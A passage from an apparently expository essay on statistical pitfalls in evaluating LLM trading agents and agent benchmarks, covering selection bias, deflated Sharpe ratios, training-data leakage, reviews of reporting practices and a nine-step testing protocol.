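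Agent benchmarks are much smaller. In the AIRA2 experiments, 90 runs on 30 contests still left a standard error of about 3.5 points. If that error were independent for each version of an agent, the best of ten equally good versions would look 5.5 points better than it is. The true inflation would be smaller, because some of the error comes from which contests are in the benchmark, and that affects every version alike. After 24 hours, the leading system scored 81.5 and the next five scored between 68.2 and 72.7, so luck could easily reorder those five. Big differences are still easy to see, such as the gap between these systems and an agent from 2025 that scored 39.5.

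Heavy computing requirements provide some protection against overfitting. Testing one agent on 30 contests, with three 72-hour runs per contest on eight processors, takes about 52,000 processor-hours, so few people will try 100 versions. But these requirements also discourage researchers from adding contests, which would reduce the error more than repeating the old ones. They also don't limit the search inside a run, where the agent can test many programs.

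### Economic forecasts as a case in between

In economic forecasting the signal can be strong, because last month's unemployment rate is a good guide to this month's. But there is little data to test on, because there is only one economy and most figures appear once a month.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a live test called LiveMacroEval. Agents that can search the web estimate 16 American economic indicators every hour until the official figures come out, so they can't remember or look up the answers. When the researchers let GPT-5 continue after the figures were published, its estimates jumped to match them. This shows that if agents in a historical replay can search pages published after the simulated date, the test will measure their ability to look up answers.

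The main score compares agents with the median forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg. It uses past market reactions to convert an agent's disagreement with that consensus into a predicted move in share prices around the release, then compares the prediction with the actual move. A perfect prediction scores 1, and the consensus scores 0. The table covers releases from December 2025 to early May 2026 and includes ARIMA forecasts for comparison.

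| Forecaster | Last estimate before release | Median estimate on the previous day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | −0.017 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −0.132 |
| ARIMA | −0.118 | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | −0.168 |

GPT-5's performance did not differ significantly from that of the consensus, which is hard to beat. Inflation and retail sales accounted for most of the agents' shortfall, while some agents beat the consensus on production and housing. The top two models swap places depending on when the estimate is made, so checking both times and reporting only the better result would mean selecting results by their outcome. Zhao and colleagues report both, and use the last estimate as their main measure because the consensus also changes until shortly before the release.

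The test produced hundreds of thousands of estimates but far fewer independent results. In one part of the study, GPT-5 made 1,423 simulated hourly bets on economic growth, and a single published figure settled all of them. In the main score, consumer prices and a survey of manufacturers carry 61% of the weight, and the 16 indicators together count as much as 4.7 equally weighted ones. The published error ranges allow for uncertainty about past market reactions but not for the luck of which releases fell within the test, so they are probably too narrow.

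Picking the best agent for each indicator can easily mislead here. The average agent beat the consensus on four of the 16 indicators, while the best agent for each indicator beat it on 12. But if four agents each had an independent 50% chance of beating the consensus on each indicator, the best agent for each would beat it on about 15. Zhao and colleagues clearly label the best-agent comparison as hindsight.

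In a July and August 2026 comparison of three ways of running Claude Sonnet 4.5, the plain version scored −0.080, one with a financial-analysis tool scored −0.055, and a team of agents that checked each other's work scored +0.020. The team got the direction of surprises right 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the plain version, and predicted smaller surprises. The improvement is plausible, but the team was the best of three versions over two months, so some of its lead may be due to chance.

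### Correcting scores other than the Sharpe ratio

Luck is easy to estimate when an agent either passes or fails each task. An agent that solves half of 100 independent tasks has a standard error of five points. If 20 configurations were all equally good at this level, the best score among them would average 59.5%, so a winner should score at least that much before a reader credits it with skill. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio applies the same kind of threshold to Sharpe ratios. Calculating the threshold for agents requires the same kind of trial log that Gencay keeps for trading strategies, and Gencay argues that any agent that searches and reports its own best result needs one.

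A score on a sealed test, or unused hold-out, needs no such correction if only the chosen configuration is run on it, but if five equally good finalists were run, the best score would again be about six points too high. For public rankings, Singh and colleagues recommend permanently publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting each company to perhaps three versions at a time.

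A researcher who wants to report several improvements instead of one winner can sensibly control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 prompts and a 5% limit on the false discovery rate, it compares the smallest p-value with a cutoff of 0.25%, the second with 0.5% and so on up to 5%. It finds the last p-value that is within its cutoff and counts that result and all those before it as improvements. The p-values have to reflect the number of independent tasks, since repeated runs on the same task add much less evidence than new tasks do.

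Other methods restrict what people or agents can learn from hidden data. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* describes Dwork and colleagues' hold-outs, which add random noise to the scores they return. In the worst case, the number of questions they can safely answer is roughly the square of the number for an ordinary hold-out. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) proposes a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats that best score, so participants can't build on small random gains.

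These methods work best with large test sets. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small. On a benchmark of 30 pass-or-fail tasks, the score of an agent that solves half of them has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so a margin wide enough to rule out chance would also hide most real improvements.

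## What would a credible test of a long-running agent require?

Few published tests of trading agents guard against all the errors that can inflate a score. Zhang's audit, which also counted how many papers disclosed their trials, shows how few. Zhang began with 91 papers and, before classifying any of them, registered the list, ten questions to ask about each, five predictions and the analysis program. Sixteen papers turned out to have no trading test. These are the results for the other 75:

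| Practice | Papers |
|---|---|
| Deducted no trading costs | 38 (51%) |
| Estimated trading costs from market data | 7 (9%) |
| Tested after the training cutoff, tested live or used a model trained only on earlier text | 21 (28%) |
| Reported a result adjusted for the number of trials | 7 (9%) |
| Compared the agent with buying and holding or an index | 47 (63%) |
| Released code | 22 (29%) |
| Deducted costs, controlled for leakage and reported a trial count | 5 (7%) |

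The median test lasted 12 months, and about a quarter lasted six months or less. Of the 54 papers that gave the number of assets, 20 used ten or fewer.

For 51 papers, Zhang could not confirm that the test period came after the model's training cutoff, and 50 of these (98%) had no control for memory. The 98% makes the field look worse than it is because it excludes the 24 papers whose tests were known to start after the cutoff. Zhang's first calculation gave 100% because the program had selected papers by whether they lacked a control. Zhang corrected the program and kept the original output.

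Three of the five predictions failed. One was about trial counts, and the other two were that shorter tests and tests that ignored costs would have higher Sharpe ratios. The data could neither confirm nor refute those two, because only 13 papers stated a usable ratio in their abstract or conclusion, and only two of those ignored costs.

When a second language model repeated the classification for 18 papers, it agreed with the first every time on costs but only 89% of the time on leakage and trial counts. The two models could also have made the same mistakes. Zhang has a commercial interest in the subject, so it matters that others can check the published classifications.

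### Do other reviews agree?

Other reviews give different figures, largely because they use different standards. *Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026) found some treatment of costs or turnover in 14 of 30 studies, but rated all 14 as incomplete. It found a clearly separate test period in 21 studies, and at least some code, prompts, data or similar material in 18. These figures are provisional because, according to Zhang, a later version of the review withholds its counts until the authors have validated them.

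Xu and colleagues rated 18 studies on timing, model memory, choice of assets, costs, selection and coverage of different market conditions. No study fully met any of the first five criteria. It is unclear how many met the sixth, because the number is four in the text but six in a table. The ratings are based on what each paper reports, so a sound study could still fail.

For 48 of the 80 trading systems in the survey by Xia and colleagues, the system's researchers explained how they chose assets or handled failed companies. About as many systems, 47, had explicit costs, and all but one of these came from the second of two literature searches (46 of 61 systems, compared with 1 of 19 in the first). The searches and the coding also differed, so this does not show that practice has improved.

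The share of studies that account for costs therefore ranges from zero to 59%, depending on the standard. Reviewers also disagree about individual papers. Nguyen and Pham say TradingAgents has a control for contamination by training data, but Xu and colleagues found nothing in its paper about the model's memory. Reviewers agree that important details are often missing, but they covered many of the same papers, so their findings are not independent.

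### Reporting standards compared

Several of these reviewers also suggest what future studies should report. Zhang asks for six lines that a reader could check in a minute. Xia and colleagues make seven recommendations, Nguyen and Pham set five minimum standards, and Xu and colleagues propose a seven-part protocol.

| Item | Zhang | Xia and colleagues | Nguyen and Pham | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
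| Trading costs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the researchers chose the assets | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training cutoff or another memory control | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number of trials | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison with a benchmark | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Results from several periods | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Code or decision logs | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only trading costs appear in all four. Zhang also asks for the break-even cost, the level of trading costs at which the result would disappear.

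Each of the shorter lists has a gap. A backtest on today's largest companies could satisfy all six lines of Zhang's list, because they cover how many assets the agent traded but not how the researcher chose them. Nguyen and Pham name overfitting as a common failure but don't ask for the number of trials. Xia and colleagues recommend an untouched hold-out for repeated searches, which is a reasonable substitute for a trial count, but don't mention the language model's training cutoff. The protocol by Xu and colleagues is the most complete and would take the most work to follow.

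*The Alpha Illusion* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes six reporting protocols that help readers tell what kind of evidence a study offers, according to *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, a newsletter article about the paper. A study might claim to present a historical backtest, a prototype, a product ready for use or an agent that can trade autonomously, and each claim has its own minimum standard of evidence. This prevents the common exaggeration of treating a short backtest as proof that an agent is ready to manage money.

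### A protocol in nine steps

A reporting standard tells researchers what to disclose after a test. Several errors are only preventable beforehand, so the order of the steps matters.

1. **State the claim and the smallest effect that matters.** An agent may beat Treasury bills without beating the market. If researchers choose the comparison after seeing the results, they can pick the most flattering one. The smallest useful effect also determines how long the test must be.

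2. **Fix the model version, prompt, trading rules, cost assumptions and end date.** This stops researchers from adjusting the agent to the results or ending the test at a good moment. A long-running agent changes as it adds to its memory, so researchers have to fix the rules for those changes instead. Xia and colleagues recommend specifying what the agent may update, when, and from which period's data. They would also limit how often it can revise a plan, because an agent that keeps revising may stop only when a trade happens to look profitable.

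3. **Log every trial from the start.** The log should include abandoned versions and work on other platforms, so that the correction for selection covers the whole search. Xu and colleagues note that a log begun later can't recover earlier exploration.

4. **Use point-in-time data that include failed companies.** This prevents survivorship bias and early access to news or corrected accounts. The rule for choosing assets must not depend on the test period either. FinCon's designers required more than 800 news articles per company across the training and test periods combined, so a company that dropped out of the news during the test was less likely to qualify.

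5. **Control for memory.** The sealed test should begin after the model's training cutoff, and preferably after its release. Researchers can develop the agent on older data, but they may end up choosing the configuration that makes best use of the model's memory.

6. **Compare the agent with passive and random ones.** Comparisons with an index fund and with random stocks from the same sectors, as in Wang's benchmark, keep researchers from mistaking a rising market for skill.

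7. **Open the sealed period once, for one configuration.** A second attempt would make the period in-sample. If researchers run the agent several times, they should report the average, not the best run.

8. **Correct for trials.** A result from data that helped choose the configuration needs the Deflated Sharpe Ratio (DSR), calculated from the full log. The result of a single configuration on the sealed period does not.

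9. **Confirm the result live, for a length of time set in advance.** A live test can expose errors in the simulator that every earlier step missed. If researchers later replay the same days in the simulator, they can compare its prices and costs with the real ones within weeks, long before the profits mean anything.

None of these steps can replace another. When Gencay gave a strategy the next day's returns, it passed both the DSR and the hold-out, so only correct data would have stopped it.

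Cost assumptions need particular care because they can change which agent wins as well as how much it earns. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (2026) describes a way to check this by running twelve trading policies on the same market data under six sets of assumptions about how orders are filled. For a single agent, Xu and colleagues cite a one-year reproduction of TradingAgents on five stocks, in which costs reduced the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

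### The protocol applied to one agent

Suppose a company builds an agent that trades US stocks once a day. The company tries 40 configurations and reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.8, after trading costs, over nine months that began after the model's training cutoff. The meaning of that figure depends on which data the company used to choose a configuration.

| | Best of 40 on the nine months | Chosen on earlier data, then run once |
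|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio to beat | 2.5 | 0 |
| Confidence that the agent beats it | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Sharpe ratio needed for 0.95 | 4.4 | 1.9 |

In the first case, the company ran all 40 configurations on the nine months and reported the best. The standard error over nine months is about 1.15, and the best of 40 independent configurations with no skill would average 2.19 standard errors above zero, or about 2.5. The reported 1.8 is less than luck would usually produce. If the configurations were similar enough to amount to only eight independent trials, the threshold would fall to 1.7 and the DSR would rise to 0.54, still far below 0.95. The company has no evidence of skill, but it could freeze the winner and run it once on later months.

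In the second case, the company chose the configuration on earlier data and tested it only once on the nine months. An agent with no skill would do at least this well about 6% of the time. That is encouraging, but the 95% interval for the true Sharpe ratio runs from about −0.5 to 4.1.

So far the comparison is only with Treasury bills. Suppose the agent beat them by 18 percentage points a year with a volatility of 10%, the market beat them by 15 points with a volatility of 12%, and the agent had a beta of 0.6. Market exposure then explains 0.6 × 15 = 9 points, which leaves an alpha of 9 points. With a standard error of about 8 points, the 95% interval for alpha is roughly −7 to +25 points. Suppose the agent also beat 850 of 1,000 portfolios of random stocks from the same sectors. An agent without skill would do at least that well 15% of the time.

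The company can truthfully claim that its agent had a Sharpe ratio of 1.8 after trading costs, over nine months that the model's training data probably didn't cover, and that no other configuration was tested on those months. It can't claim that the agent beats the market, that it picks stocks well or that investors should expect 1.8 in future. The results don't show that the agent lacks skill, either. They also cover only one set of market conditions, so they provide little evidence of how the agent would perform in a crash.

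The first step would have revealed this problem before the test began. An agent needs a true Sharpe ratio of about 3.3 to have an 80% chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2 in nine months. Suppose the smallest alpha that mattered to the company was 3% a year. If this agent's true alpha were 3%, the test would have to run for about 21 years for the t-statistic to average 2.

The smallest useful alpha depends partly on the cost of running the agent. Xia and colleagues estimate the yearly cost by multiplying the number of trading days, the decisions per day and the price of each request. Nguyen and Pham put the cost of a seven-agent system at $0.50 to $2.00 per daily decision. At $2.00, running the system for a year costs about $500. That is 0.05% of a $1 million account but 5% of a $10,000 account, which is more than half of the estimated alpha.

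The remaining step is a live test. If the true Sharpe ratio is 1.8, the test would need about two and a half years to have an 80% chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2. If the true ratio is half that, it would need about ten years.

### Cost, secrecy and short-lived models

The model fees for such a protocol are modest if the agent trades once a day. At Nguyen and Pham's prices, five runs of one configuration through the nine months would cost between about $470 and $1,900. Running all 40 configurations five times each would cost $19,000 to $76,000, so opening the sealed period for only one of them also saves money. Fees would matter much more for an agent that trades every minute.

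Good historical data and the wait for new data are likely to be greater burdens. A small team can respond by narrowing its claim. For example, Xu and colleagues accept a fixed list of companies, even if it lacks a record of failures, as long as the researcher chose the list before the test period and draws conclusions only about those companies.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because a trading firm has good reason to hide its prompts. Zhang cites evidence that trading signals weaken after publication. However, a reader can check for selection without seeing the prompts. A few summary figures about the winning configuration and the trials are enough to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR). To have the probability of backtest overfitting estimated, the firm could show an auditor every configuration's daily returns under a confidentiality agreement.

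Before the test, the firm could also publish a digital fingerprint of its protocol, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the document. This would prove that the protocol existed by that date, but not that it was the only one. The firm could publish 40 fingerprints in different places and later reveal only the one for the protocol that performed best. A shared public register that lists every entry by each firm would make this harder, though an outsider would still have to trust that the trial log was complete.

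The most difficult objection is that developers often replace a model before a useful test can end. Even an ideal two-and-a-half-year live test would measure a model that nobody uses any more. Applying the result to the new model would be a mistake, because it may trade differently. The new model's training data may also cover the test period, so Xu and colleagues want a fresh check for memorization each time someone reuses a period with a new version.

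A company could test its procedure for building and updating agents instead of testing a single model. It would commit to a rule such as "switch to the developer's newest model one month after release, with the same prompt and risk limits", and then keep one continuous live record. After three years and perhaps four models, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio would be about 0.58, half that of the nine-month test. The record would be evidence about the procedure, but not about any one model. The company would have to write the rule in advance, since choosing between the old and new models by their recent profits would add trials.

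Another option is to make claims that take less time to test. Wang's test of a cash rule showed that a few runs can be enough to establish how an instruction changes an agent's behaviour. A company can check within weeks whether a new model respects position limits and reports its trades accurately, and wait to make claims about profit until it has the data to support them.
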